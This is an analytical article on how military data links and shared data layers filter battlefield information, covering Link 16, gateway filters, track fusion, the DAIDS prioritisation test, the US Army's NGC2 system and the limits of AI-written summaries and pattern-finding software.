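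Western aircraft and warships exchange tracks mainly over Link 16, an encrypted radio network that jumps between 51 frequencies to resist jamming. It entered US service in the 1980s and is still spreading. The Aviationist's *Photos Confirm Link 16 Capability on Select A-10s* (2026) reports that some A-10 ground-attack aircraft, which had long lacked Link 16, now have it.

Link 16 users take turns to transmit. Northrop Grumman, which makes data link equipment, explains in its guide *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) that each second contains 128 time slots. A terminal transmits in its own slots and listens in the rest. A slot holds 3, 6 or 12 words of 70 bits, depending on how tightly the terminal packs the data. Even at the tightest packing, one channel carries only about 107,500 bits per second, so a five-megabyte photograph would need every slot for more than six minutes.

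Most Link 16 traffic consists of short messages with fixed fields for data such as position, identity, vehicle type and nationality. Users can also send free text, speech and images, but these take up slots that could have carried tracks.

Before the mission, planners divide the slots among participation groups, each covering a subject such as surveillance, air control, electronic warfare or the exchange of targets between fighters. Each group's share depends on how many units need it and how often, and planners then divide that share among the group's members. A unit joins only the groups its job requires. A radar aircraft that directs others will probably join all the groups that apply to it, and a fighter may join only a few.

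Group membership can determine what a pilot sees. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US military manual that uses an older name for Link 16, describes the F-14D, a now-retired Navy fighter. The F-14D's computer could not process tracks from the surveillance group, so its crew depended on the tracks that a radar aircraft sent through the air control group and on whatever other F-14Ds shared.

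Fixed shares also limit how fresh the information is. Suppose planners give surveillance a quarter of the slots, or 384 in each 12-second cycle. If an aircraft has to relay every message to units over the horizon, the repeats take up half of those slots, leaving enough to update 192 tracks per cycle at one track per slot. If there are 300 aircraft to track, a full update takes almost 19 seconds, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 4.7 kilometres in that time. Some networks let units request extra slots from a shared pool, but planners have to set the pool aside in advance.

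### Filters at the gateways

A gateway copies messages from one data link to another, for example between Link 16 and Link 11, an older naval link. A US military standard, MIL-STD-6020, specifies what a gateway forwards and how it translates each field. MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024) lists it among the standards MITRE helps users apply, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a version from April 2021. The examples below come from the 2000 manual, and newer equipment has replaced many of the systems in it.

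Some filters exist to prevent overload. Link 16 could supply more tracks than the display systems on some Link 11 ships could handle, so planners could write filters into the order that set up the links. The Patriot air-defence system tracked every radar return in its area, which could fill up other units' systems without its crew knowing. Patriot's own filters reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

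Gateways also try to avoid sending duplicates by comparing tracks from both links and forwarding one only if its track quality is higher. On Link 16, track quality is a grade from 0 to 15 for how accurately the sender knows the position. A precise track with the wrong identity could therefore displace a less precise one with the right identity, unless someone sends a separate message to dispute it.

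Translation also loses information. On ships with older combat systems, converting a Link 16 message removed its extra detail and some of its precision. The operator also could not tell which link the message had come from, though knowing this would have helped when two tracks disagreed.

The Air Land Sea Application Center describes a gateway that dropped tracks because of a wrong assumption. The gateway treated any ship or aircraft transmitting its own position on Link 16 as also sharing its tracks there, so it did not copy those tracks from Link 11. But a ship or aircraft could use Link 16 for air control and Link 11 for surveillance. Units that had only Link 16 then saw its position but received none of its tracks. This is a miss, although no software had judged the tracks irrelevant.

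Someone has to notice such gaps. In US joint forces, a joint interface control officer coordinates the network of links in a theatre of operations, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2014).

### Conclusions in place of sensor returns

Before a fighter shares a track, its computer decides which sensor returns come from the same object, merges them and estimates what the object is. The pilot and anyone who receives the track see the result as a symbol on a display.

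In the F-35, a fusion system compares data from other aircraft with data from the F-35's own sensors and combines them into what Northrop Grumman calls a "simplified" picture for the pilot. The exact method is not public, but a textbook version shows what merging does. Suppose the computer predicts an aircraft's position with a typical error of 300 metres, and then receives a return from a sensor with a typical error of 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the two positions should typically differ by

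√(300² + 400²) = 500 metres.

A return 600 metres from the prediction is close enough for the computer to add it to the existing track, but one 2,000 metres away is four times the typical difference, so the computer starts a new track.

The computer merges the 600-metre return with the prediction by averaging the two positions, weighting each in proportion to one divided by the square of its error. This gives the prediction, which is more accurate, 64% of the weight and the return 36%. The track moves 216 metres towards the return, and its typical error falls to 240 metres.

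Combining two positions gives a more accurate one if both belong to the same aircraft. But if they belong to two aircraft flying 600 metres apart, the computer reports a single aircraft somewhere between them, with a higher stated accuracy than before. Later returns may reveal the mistake, but someone who receives only the track cannot check it, because the message does not include the original measurements. Sending all of them would solve this, but Link 16 has too little capacity.

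F-35s share data with each other over MADL, a fast directional link that is hard for an enemy to detect. When the guide appeared in 2014, only similar aircraft could receive this richer data. Others had to rely on Link 16, which is easier to detect, so the F-35 does not transmit on it when trying to stay hidden. A nearby F-16 pilot may therefore lack a track that the F-35 has, even if it would help.

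### The friendly positions nearest the target

Pilots who attack close to their own troops need to know where those troops are. The Situational Awareness Data Link (SADL) connects attack aircraft to EPLRS, a family of Army radios that report their own positions. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, A-10 pilots used to mark friendly and enemy positions on paper maps in grease pencil, but SADL updates these positions automatically on a moving map.

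At the start of an attack, the display narrows this down to a few friendly positions. Secondary accounts usually give the number as five, but are vague about whether these are the closest to the aircraft or to the target. Only distance from the target would make sense as a safety check, since the troops closest to it are in the most danger. The rule is much simpler than DSPro's scoring, and it keeps the display readable when hundreds of radios may be in the area.

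Its main weakness is that a unit without a compatible radio does not appear on the display. This could be an allied patrol, a team with a different type of tracker or a squad whose radio has failed. Civilians do not appear either. An empty area on the display means only that no radio has reported from there, but a pilot could easily think it has no friendly troops.

The limit of five can also hide units that do have radios. If a platoon 300 metres east of the target has five radios, they fill the display, and a second platoon 350 metres to the west does not appear. A pilot who plans the attack to avoid the first platoon might fly directly over the second. Each symbol also marks only the radio's position, while the soldiers around it may be spread over a wide area.

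Gateways fill some of the gaps. FlightGlobal describes gateways on refuelling aircraft that connect SADL to Link 16, and reports a separate US Air Force demonstration in which a system sent positions from trackers carried by special-operations teams to an F-15E over Link 16. Fitting Link 16 to A-10s gives their pilots another source of positions. These measures add only units that already transmit their position in some form, so ground controllers still need to tell pilots by voice where everyone else is.

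### DAIDS and the meaning of "critical"

Army helicopters have had to share information over links much slower than Link 16. *DAIDS* (Haglich, Kopack and Van Brackle, 2007) described a system for the Army's aviation technology directorate that ranked each message separately for each recipient. DAIDS is now historical, and later filters such as DSPro and SMARTNet address the same problem.

With DAIDS, each helicopter, drone or infantry unit runs a small program, called a proxy, for every teammate. The proxy stores the teammate's user context and, between updates, assumes that the teammate keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. When a drone detects something, each proxy gives the report a priority from 0 (never send) to 1,000 (send immediately):

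priority = 400 + context score + content score

The context score depends on factors such as whether the recipient is using its own sensors and how closely it works with the sender. The content score depends on whether the target is hostile and on its type, distance and speed. For artillery, the developers used a simpler rule that gave 1,000 to any report from the unit's area of interest and 0 to all others.

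The proxies need up-to-date contexts, but updates use the same radio link as the reports. DAIDS therefore starts an update at 550 points and adds 25 at each attempt to send it, about every 50 seconds. An update still unsent after 15 minutes reaches 1,000 points.

Some of DAIDS's rules were less well developed. When one transmission went to every recipient, DAIDS averaged the report's priority across them, so a report with a priority of 900 for one helicopter could drop to 700 because two other units needed it less. Haglich and colleagues suggested using the highest priority instead. They also wanted large images to wait, but their printed formula divides the image's size by 100, which gives larger images a higher priority.

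The researchers tested DAIDS in a simulated 40-minute scenario in which a drone sent reports to helicopters and infantry at 1,200 baud, a quarter of the rate they considered typical for an Army network. Critical reports arrived 27 times as fast as the average report. When the system sent reports in the order they arose, critical ones arrived slightly slower than average. The gain shrank when more capacity was available.

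Speeding up some reports delayed others. In six repeat runs, critical reports took an average of four minutes to arrive, normal ones 49 minutes and minor ones two hours. Much of the information would have arrived after the 40 minutes were over.

The 27-fold gain also depends on who decides what is critical. A retired Army aviation general who consulted for the developers rated the reports, and the developers based the scoring rules on the general's guidelines. They then compared the results with ratings by a representative of the Army sponsor. The delays below are calculated from their published figures.

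| Who rated the reports critical | Number of reports | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' consultant | 344 | 3.4 minutes |
| Army sponsor | 208 | 90 minutes |
| Both | 27 | 5.6 minutes |
| All reports, critical or not | 5,292 | 96 minutes |

DAIDS had almost no benefit when measured by the sponsor's ratings. The consultant had rated 165 of the sponsor's 208 critical reports as minor, and on average those 165 arrived later than they would have if DAIDS had treated all reports alike. Haglich and colleagues concluded that the system helps only when its rules match what the recipient needs. The test shows that DAIDS followed its rules well, but also that two informed people looking at the same simple scenario could disagree almost completely about which reports mattered most. Better software would not resolve that disagreement.

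### Merging on the way up, trimming on the way down

A headquarters builds its picture from the positions of individual soldiers and vehicles, so reporting rules at the lowest level affect every level above. Under the adaptive rules in the SMARTNet experiment, for example, a soldier on foot reported after every 12.5 metres during an assault, but a vehicle only after every 80. Judd, Lorke and colleagues calculated in *Upping the IQ of Army's Digital Communications* that if both moved at five kilometres per hour, the soldier would report every 9 seconds and the vehicle every 55. On the map, soldiers walking beside the vehicle would appear to move away from it, and the vehicle would then jump forward.

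These errors matter less at a division headquarters, which sees units instead of individual vehicles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) sets out how US forces combined their maps. The air, land, maritime and special-operations commands each compiled a picture of their own forces and contacts. A joint task force merged these pictures into one, which fed the common operational picture for the theatre. One unit symbol could stand for a collection of soldiers, weapons and vehicles.

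Merging makes the map readable, but it hides how a unit is arranged. If a company is split between the two ends of a valley, a symbol at its average position marks a place where nobody is. Merging can also hide the number of sources. Three reports that all began with the same drone may look like independent confirmation once a staff officer has combined them.

Where reporting was not automatic, people had to type in the information, which the instruction warned could overburden them. Commanders could therefore limit manual reports to the "most operationally significant items". An officer then had to decide what was significant before higher headquarters saw anything.

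Information is also lost on the way down. Each headquarters turns the order it receives into tasks for its own units, so a company commander learns the company's objective and boundaries but much less about the rest of the plan. Intelligence staff remove details that could reveal a secret source, but this may also remove the evidence the company commander needs to judge whether a report is reliable. Law or diplomacy may limit sharing with allies. If there was no sharing agreement, the task force had to raise the matter with its higher command and the State Department.

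The software also let each user filter the shared database by area of responsibility and command role. This is useful across most of a company's area but risky at its edges, because the filter could hide an enemy vehicle that is in another unit's area but may be only a few hundred metres away.

### One sighting, three recipients

The following trace is illustrative. It applies the practices above to an invented case, and a real force might use different formats or equipment.

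At 14:02, a camera beside a road films three trucks stopping near a bridge. Six people get out, and two of them start digging. Software in the camera classifies the vehicles as trucks with 80% confidence. A soldier at the company's command post marks them as hostile, because no friendly vehicles should be there.

| Step | What arrives | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to company | "Three trucks, stationary, 14:02, 80%", with one small still image | The video, including the digging |
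| Company to gateway to pilot | A Link 16 ground track with a position, a track quality and the labels "hostile" and "vehicle" | The image, the 80% and the soldier's reason for choosing "hostile" |
| Pilot's map to attack display | The target and the five closest friendly radios | Friendly radios further away |
| Company to battalion and brigade | One report that combines this sighting with two others from the same road | The separate times and positions, and which sensor made each sighting |
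| Brigade to division | One symbol for an enemy platoon near the bridge | The number of trucks and the uncertainty about what they are |

An engineer team without a compatible radio is working 200 metres from the bridge. The team is missing from the pilot's display because it was never on the network, not because any of these steps removed it.

The company knows the most about the trucks, but does not know that anyone is digging. The pilot has a precise position but no sign of the engineers. The division's map shows an enemy platoon, although the only evidence may be three trucks that the same camera reported more than once. If the links are working, the company can ask for the video, and the pilot can ask the company by radio whether any friendly troops are nearby. An analyst at the division could also ask for the video, but nothing on the map shows that it exists.

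## What changes when all the data sits in one shared store?

A shared data layer is a common store and exchange from which many military applications draw the same data. With one, the division's analyst could have found the roadside camera's video of the bridge, because the video would have had an entry in a searchable catalogue whether or not the company mentioned it in a report.

Each source typically publishes its information objects with labels for place, time and type, and applications receive them by subscribing or sending a query. The convoy's map might subscribe to hostile vehicles within two kilometres of its route, and an artillery program to any target whose position is accurate enough to fire at. An analyst could query for all footage of the bridge since noon. The camera doesn't need a list of recipients, and a program written next year can use its video without a new gateway.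 On Link 16, planners have to settle most of these arrangements before the mission.

A shared store does not make the radios any faster. The store consists of many computers that copy data to one another, because a unit that kept everything in a distant data centre would have no data when its link failed. An hour of video at two megabits per second takes two hours to copy over a one-megabit-per-second link. A sensible design therefore copies only the catalogue entry at first and sends the video when someone asks for it. An analyst would know at once that the video existed, but might wait two hours to see it.

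Someone still has to set the rules for what to copy, who may see it and which subscriptions each application starts with. Those rules now determine much of what radio operators and network planners once decided.

### The layers of NGC2

NGC2 is the US Army's attempt to build such a system for its whole force. Each older system managed one function, such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace, according to an Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service. *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (Smith, 2026) lists four layers in NGC2: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. An information object can fail to reach a soldier at any of these layers.

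| Layer | What it contains | How an object can fail to reach a soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Satellite links, private 5G and ground radio | The link breaks or is too slow |
| Infrastructure | Servers and small computers in the field | No nearby computer has a copy when the link fails |
| Data | The store, its catalogue and tools that convert formats | The label is wrong, the subscription is too narrow or the soldier lacks permission |
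| Applications | Maps and programs for artillery, planning and logistics | The map hides it or a summary leaves it out |

Two divisions tested prototypes. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado worked with Anduril, a defence technology company, on all four layers, under an agreement from July 2025 worth nearly $100 million. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii worked with Lockheed Martin, mainly on the data layer. Its prototype ran on the division's existing network and computers, according to Taylor (2026), in *Command and control prototype demonstrated during U.S. Army exercise by Lockheed Martin*.

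### Thousands of objects or none

In January 2026, during Lightning Surge 1, the first of its NGC2 exercises, the 25th Division had a shared store without a working filter. Software from the data company Palantir held thousands of data objects, and the division could take all of them or none. "There wasn't a way to control the flow," Lt. Col. Adam Brinkman, the division's head of communications, said in Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles*. Before Lightning Surge 2 in February, Lockheed Martin and Palantir built an application inside Palantir's software that let the division select objects and push only those to the data layer.

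As Brinkman describes it, the tool selects objects before they reach the data layer, although Defense One presents it as a way to control how much appears on soldiers' screens. If nobody pushes an object to the data layer, every application that depends on the layer lacks that object, so the selection is much harder to undo than hiding a map symbol.

In Lightning Surge 2, one of those applications was the Army's artillery software. It took targeting information from the data layer, and the fire direction centre used it to calculate how to aim the guns (Bailey, 2026). A single choice about what to push could therefore affect both the map and the artillery. The tool has one advantage over automatic scoring, which is that its users know which kinds of object they left out.

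Other sorting remained manual. The division wanted software to separate classified from unclassified data, because staff were spending hours moving information between two sets of computers. It also wanted NGC2 to choose the best satellite or 5G connection automatically, because each manual switch had taken significant engineering effort. The Army as a whole has responded partly by adding people. In April 2026 it launched a Data Operations Center, where "master data brokers" help commanders get the right information in time, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

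### A common baseline and a test in the desert

In June 2026 the Army ended the competition between the two data layers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril leads a common baseline that joins its Lattice software to Palantir's Foundry so data can move between computers in the field and the cloud. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of available data and services, and tools for converting data and connecting separate stores. Lockheed Martin lost the data layer contest but still leads NGC2's implementation in the 25th Division. The Army aimed to synchronize the two divisions by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*).

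With a common baseline, both divisions can use the same labels and catalogue while each still picks its own applications. But one bad label or permission rule can affect both. A September 2025 Army memo had already warned that the early prototype could not control who saw what.

The tests grew quickly. In May 2026, the Army jammed its own network during the Ivy Mass exercise. The 4th Division's system there had more than 160 computers in the field, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). In July the division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day event against a dedicated opposing force. The event involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies, according to Terrill's *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*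 (2026).

Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of poor connections. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets. During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving strangely and automatically quarantined it. Quarantine limits the damage from a hacked program, but soldiers also lose the information that program showed them.

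Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that soldiers used T-shirts soaked in ice water to cool the hardware in the desert heat. A new set of drones was not connected to NGC2 at the time, so a report from one of them could enter the shared store only if somebody added it. The engineers without a compatible radio were missing from the pilot's display for a similar reason.

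The 4th Division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized". In its announcement, the Army credits NGC2 with faster targeting but gives no times and no count of relevant reports that failed to reach someone. The test is good evidence that a division can run on a shared data layer in harsh conditions, but much weaker evidence that the right people got the right data.

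NGC2 fielding has started but is uneven. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). It will get the data and application layers later, so for now it has the new network without the shared store. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers, with the first software due in October. Anduril's contract for this work starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion over five years.

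I Corps wants NGC2 across the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 (September 2027), but its commander said in October that this depends on resources, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026). The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, MeriTalk reports, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in August 2026 that the Army had no detailed schedule or cost estimate for doing so.

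### A new text in place of the originals

Once the reports are in one place, a language model can summarize them in a paragraph for the commander. This selects information differently from DSPro, which withheld some reports but sent the others unchanged. A summary is new text that can give an impression none of the original reports gave.

Suppose the store holds one report of three hostile trucks stopped at the bridge and another of an engineer team at work 200 metres away. A model might write, "Three hostile trucks and an engineer team are near the bridge." Each part is accurate, but a reader could easily take the engineers for the enemy, a mistake that neither report could have caused alone.

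Software can also rewrite information as it enters the store. Lockheed Martin's prototype for the 25th Division included tools that process speech and chat to help soldiers file spot reports, which are short accounts of what they have just seen. If a soldier says "maybe three trucks, could be farmers" and the software fills in "vehicles: 3", the soldier's doubt never reaches later readers or any model that summarises the report.

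Other programs go beyond summaries to prediction and planning. Project Odin, a set of Army applications designed to draw on NGC2's data layer, tracks unit positions, fuel, ammunition, weather and sensor feeds, and uses them to predict what the enemy will do. An officer who had used it said that it let staff concentrate on their next action instead of tracking current and past ones (Lafontaine, 2025, *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2*). At the July 2026 test, the Army also tried COA-GPT, which drafts plans for a staff to compare. Its developers want to cut planning from days or hours to seconds (DVIDS, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

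Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue for this kind of software. They want detailed data to flow up from the field and short, selected guidance to flow back down. They cite Eppler and Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. That is a good reason to send people less, but it does not help anyone decide what to leave out. A short summary that omits the crucial report could be worse than a long one that includes it.

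Omissions are also harder to catch than made-up claims. A reader can check a claim in a summary by looking for the report that supports it, but checking for an omission requires reading all the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In practice, a unit can check only a sample. If a model leaves out something important in 2% of its summaries, a team that checks 50 of them against the originals has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. It would have to check 149 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission.

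Contradictory reports make this worse. The models tested in WARBENCH tended to pick one of two conflicting accounts. A summary written that way could hide the disagreement even if checking each sentence against its source found no error.

A US Army War College team sponsored by NGC2's director shares the concern. It considers standard AI too unpredictable for military decisions, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. The team proposes software that uses formal logic to retrieve verified facts from trusted data. This should reduce fabricated facts, but it would do less about omissions, because the commander may need a fact that nobody has verified yet. The U.S. Army's *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation* raises the related concern that digital maps and chat rooms cannot capture what is hard to measure. For example, there is no obvious map symbol for a patrol's sense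 that a village has become unusually quiet.

### Finding links between reports

Pattern-finding software looks for connections that no single report contains. Matei and Reed describe two kinds of database that help. A graph database stores people, places, events and equipment as points and their relationships as lines, so software can follow a chain from a truck to its depot to the unit the depot supplies. A vector database compares texts and images by meaning, as the Ferrara group's duplicate filter does, so a search for "fuel" can also find a report about tankers.

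Col. Jeff Pickler's unit is developing such software for the US Army in Europe. In *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026), a Business Insider article reposted by Business News Orange County, he gave the example of shipping reports, a local power cut and a fertilizer delivery, which mean little separately but together might suggest that someone is fuelling missiles. He said that software could make this connection in "minutes instead of months" because it can track thousands of reports at once, which people cannot do.

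None of the three would pass a relevance filter that scored reports one at a time, so this is an advantage of putting everything in one store. But unrelated reports can also look connected by coincidence. Suppose a region has 20 shipping reports, five power cuts and ten fertilizer deliveries a day. They can combine in 1,000 ways, and if 1% of the combinations are close enough in place and time to look connected, the software raises ten alarms a day. If someone fuels missiles there once a month and the software always detects it, about one alarm in 300 is right, so the analysts need another filter for the alarms.

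The article says that troops used the software during Dynamic Front 2026, an exercise in which the US Army and its allies practised long-range strikes in Europe. The officers were more cautious in the briefing itself, according to the transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026). Pickler said the system was still in beta and that the next year's exercise would validate it. Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter, who commanded the exercise, said the command did not use it for experiments. Dynamic Front 2026 is therefore better evidence of what the Army wants from the software than of how well the software works.

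The Army wants to be able to handle at least 1,500 targets a day. Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026) calls this figure a projection informed by the war in Ukraine. In the transcript, however, Carpenter attributed a different figure to Ukraine, the 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones that a defender might have to stop each day. Carpenter described 1,500 as a goal, high enough to achieve dominance over an enemy rather than parity.

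A rate of 1,500 targets a day means one every 58 seconds. Whether this is "beyond the human scope", as Pickler called it, depends on how long each target takes. At ten minutes each, the targets would take 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. Searching all the sensor data to find the targets is harder, and the case for automating that search is much stronger.

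### What 95% agreement would mean

Pickler also described how the developers would test whether the software was good enough. They would run 100 sets of targets through it, give the same sets to a room of analysts, and look for 90 to 95% agreement. Until the software reaches that level, people check its work at several stages.

Agreement measures how well the software reproduces the analysts' conclusions, which matters if it is going to do their job. But the test used only 100 sets, so a score of 95 is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. If the same rates applied to single targets, 90 to 95% agreement would leave 75 to 150 disagreements a day out of 1,500, and nobody could identify them unless analysts also did the work.

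An agreement percentage also counts confusing two types of truck the same as mistaking an ambulance for a rocket launcher. As with TIPS, agreement would not reveal a launcher that both the software and the analysts missed.

Two raters can agree on most reports yet disagree almost completely about which ones matter. In the DAIDS test, the developers' consultant and the Army sponsor chose very different reports as critical. If each of them judged every report, they still agreed on about 91% of them, because both considered the great majority uncritical. That would have met the lower end of Pickler's range, but two people marking the same numbers of reports at random would have agreed on about 90%.

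The goal also conflicts with the reason for building the software. Pickler's best example is a link that analysts would have taken months to find. If the software were compared with a room of analysts, it would lose a point for finding that link, unless the analysts had months to work on the same data. A better test would hide known events in old data, such as a missile launch that everyone learned about later, and count how many events the software and the analysts each found and how many false alarms each raised.

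### Ukraine, Maven and NATO

Ukraine's Delta has the advantage of being used in a real war. It began as a digital map and has become a cloud system for the whole Ukrainian military, according to Matei and Reed. Its Avengers software detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and analysts use Vezha, another part of Delta, to review drone footage and classify what they find. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta worked with 15 command systems from ten countries.

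Matei and Reed open with a scene near Bakhmut, in which a Ukrainian captain sees a single alert about an armoured column, requests a strike without looking at the full video, and destroys the column. They wrote the scene to illustrate their argument, so the software's correct guess in it is no evidence of how often Avengers is right. The number of video streams is weak evidence of its accuracy too. If the software overlooks a tank, it adds no marker, and an analyst would find the tank only by watching that stream.

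The US military's Maven Smart System focuses on targeting. Matei and Reed report that it cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. Human checking has not sped up as much. If an analyst spends five minutes checking each recommendation, that is at least five times as long as the system takes to produce it, and a backlog grows unless the unit adds analysts or checks only some of the recommendations.

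NATO cannot simply put everything in one store, because its members own their networks and set their own security rules. The Dynamic Front 2026 exercise had participants from 23 nations and linked six national networks. After months of rehearsal, the allies connected them in a sixth of the time it had taken in earlier exercises. Carpenter wants to go further and move data to a common cloud for allies. For now, an area on one ally's map may be empty only because another ally has not shared what it has seen there.

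The same barrier exists within one country's forces. In Ivy Sting 5, an exercise with the 4th Division, a US special forces group had to pass targeting data from a commercial network across classification levels, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*. US Marines took part as a distant unit. A shared catalogue could help such units find one another's data, but its entries can also be classified. If the entry for the camera's video were classified above the analyst's clearance, the analyst would again have no sign that the video existed.

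## Who sets the rules?

At least five groups of people share control over what a unit receives, and newer systems also filter with a trained model. An analyst who cannot find the roadside camera's video cannot tell who blocked access to it. A soldier may have classified it too highly, or an administrator may have set a narrow permission. The speeds below are rough estimates for a system like NGC2.

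| Decider | What it can change | How fast | Who else can see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | A report's classification and labels | Seconds to set, hours or longer to lower a classification | Anyone who gets the report |
| Commander | The list of critical information requirements, and sometimes the radio link | Minutes to hours | Everyone who gets the order |
| Signals and data staff | Links, feeds and permissions | Minutes for a switch, weeks for a new tool | Mainly other technical staff |
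| Company | The data model and default settings | Weeks | The company and the Army office that manages it |
| Trained model | Scores, rankings and summaries | At once for each report, but its habits change only with retraining | Nobody, unless someone compares versions |
| Recipient | Subscriptions, threshold and map layers | Seconds | Usually nobody |

A report has to get past all six deciders. If each one wrongly stops only 2% of the reports a unit needs, and their mistakes are independent, the unit loses about 11% of those reports.

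### From the originator to the recipient

The originator's labels affect every later step, because both permission checks and relevance scores depend on them. In a shared store, more systems also use them. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who helped design NGC2 before taking command of the 4th Infantry Division, gives an example in *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control* (2025). Intelligence staff place a red X on the map to mark an enemy position. The artillery's software uses the same X, and the logistics software detects that the artillery is firing at it and predicts how much ammunition the guns will need. Nobody has to retype anything, but if the X is in the wrong place, it is wrong for intelligence, artillery and logistics.

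Commanders influence which information is selected through their critical information requirements, a short list of what they need to know to make upcoming decisions. In US practice the list covers the commander's own forces as well as the enemy and the surroundings. It might include whether the enemy has reached a river and whether the lead battalion still has half its tanks. Subordinates can read the list in their orders, and a commander can change it by radio.

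Software applies such a list literally, without the judgement that staff officers use. In the published MISTec example, raising the priority of the requirement about a friendly helicopter from 2 to 5 would raise the score of a report of sniper fire from 17 to 20, although the report doesn't concern a helicopter. A requirement can also stay on the list after it is no longer needed. Once the commander has decided where to cross the river, reports about the other crossings keep their high priority until someone deletes the requirement.

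Some commanders also choose the radio link. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that Ellis wants signals soldiers to advise on whether to use low-orbit satellites or 5G on a given day, and commanders to make the choice and accept the risk. A commander who picks a slower link because the enemy is less likely to detect it also reduces the number of photographs that arrive.

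Signals and data staff implement these choices and make many of their own, such as which feeds to connect. Soldiers rarely see such changes. If an administrator turns off a drone's feed, the map stops showing new sightings, as it would if the enemy had left.

The company that builds the software designs its data model, which lists the things the system can record and the fields for each. If the model has a field for a vehicle's speed but none for digging, nobody can subscribe to reports of digging, however important they become. Anduril planned to revise its NGC2 prototype in cycles of three weeks' development followed by a field test and soldiers' feedback, according to its head of mission command, Zach Kramer, in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*.

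Feedback works best for faults that soldiers can see. An early version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the companies to redesign it, Axios reports, and soldiers can now log in once. If an update had instead narrowed the tablets' default subscriptions, soldiers would have had no such obvious problem to report.

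The rules in a trained model are the least visible because its developers did not write them down one by one. Ellis described AI that would "triage, organize, verify, and sort" a division's data. Verifying is the most far-reaching because the AI would judge whether a report is credible before a person reads it. In 2025 Ellis placed this work in a separate "integration layer". GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) lists no such layer and puts AI services in the data layer, under the Army's program manager for command and control data and AI.

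Retraining a model can change which reports soldiers receive without changing how many. Suppose a model passes 200 of 1,000 reports. After retraining, it still passes 200 of the same 1,000, but 40 of them are different. Network traffic looks normal, but soldiers no longer receive 40 reports that the old version would have passed. The only way to find those reports is to run the old and new versions on the same data.

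The Army also wants soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. That would help a unit that meets an unfamiliar enemy vehicle. But if two neighbouring companies adjust their copies separately, the same report could reach one and not the other without either knowing why.

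Recipients have the fastest but narrowest control over filtering. They can lower a threshold in seconds, but this restores only information that everyone else who sets the filters has let through. Their choices also affect other people. For example, a battalion may assume that a company commander has seen a warning because the software delivered it, when the commander had switched off the map layer that showed it.

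### KAoS and rules in plain English

In the late 2000s, KAoS let administrators write sharing rules in something close to English, and software enforced those rules on every device. In *Regulating the Exchange of Tactical Military Information*, Bunch, Bradshaw, Niranjan Suri and colleagues adapted it for battlefield networks. Suri later worked on DSPro. KAoS is now a historical system, but it addressed problems that NGC2's designers still face.

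At the time, American, British and police networks were separate and met at a few gateways, which checked everything that crossed. One gateway system, Radiant Mercury, ran at 150 sites. Bunch and colleagues point out that soldiers from two countries could be in the same place, with compatible radios and permission to share, and still have to send their data through a distant gateway to confirm that the sharing was allowed. If they couldn't reach the gateway, they couldn't share. KAoS put a small program called a guard on each device, so the device could check the rules itself even when it had lost its connection.

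An administrator built each rule by choosing phrases from menus. One example rule allowed US forces to send the positions of friendly units to UK forces less than five kilometres away. The software classed tanks as armoured vehicles, so a rule about armoured vehicles applied to tanks too.

Besides allowing or forbidding a message, rules could require the software to ask a person for approval, notify someone, keep a log, delay the message until a critical situation was over, or alter its contents. For example, the software could label an artillery unit as a combat unit, or replace its position with a no-fire zone. The no-fire zone would be better than either sending the position or hiding it, because allies would know not to shoot there without learning who was there.

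However, distance rules leave little time for human approval. Two vehicles driving towards each other, each travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, close a five-kilometre gap in five minutes. If the rule also requires an intelligence officer's approval and the officer takes six minutes to answer, the vehicles meet before either crew sees the other on its map.

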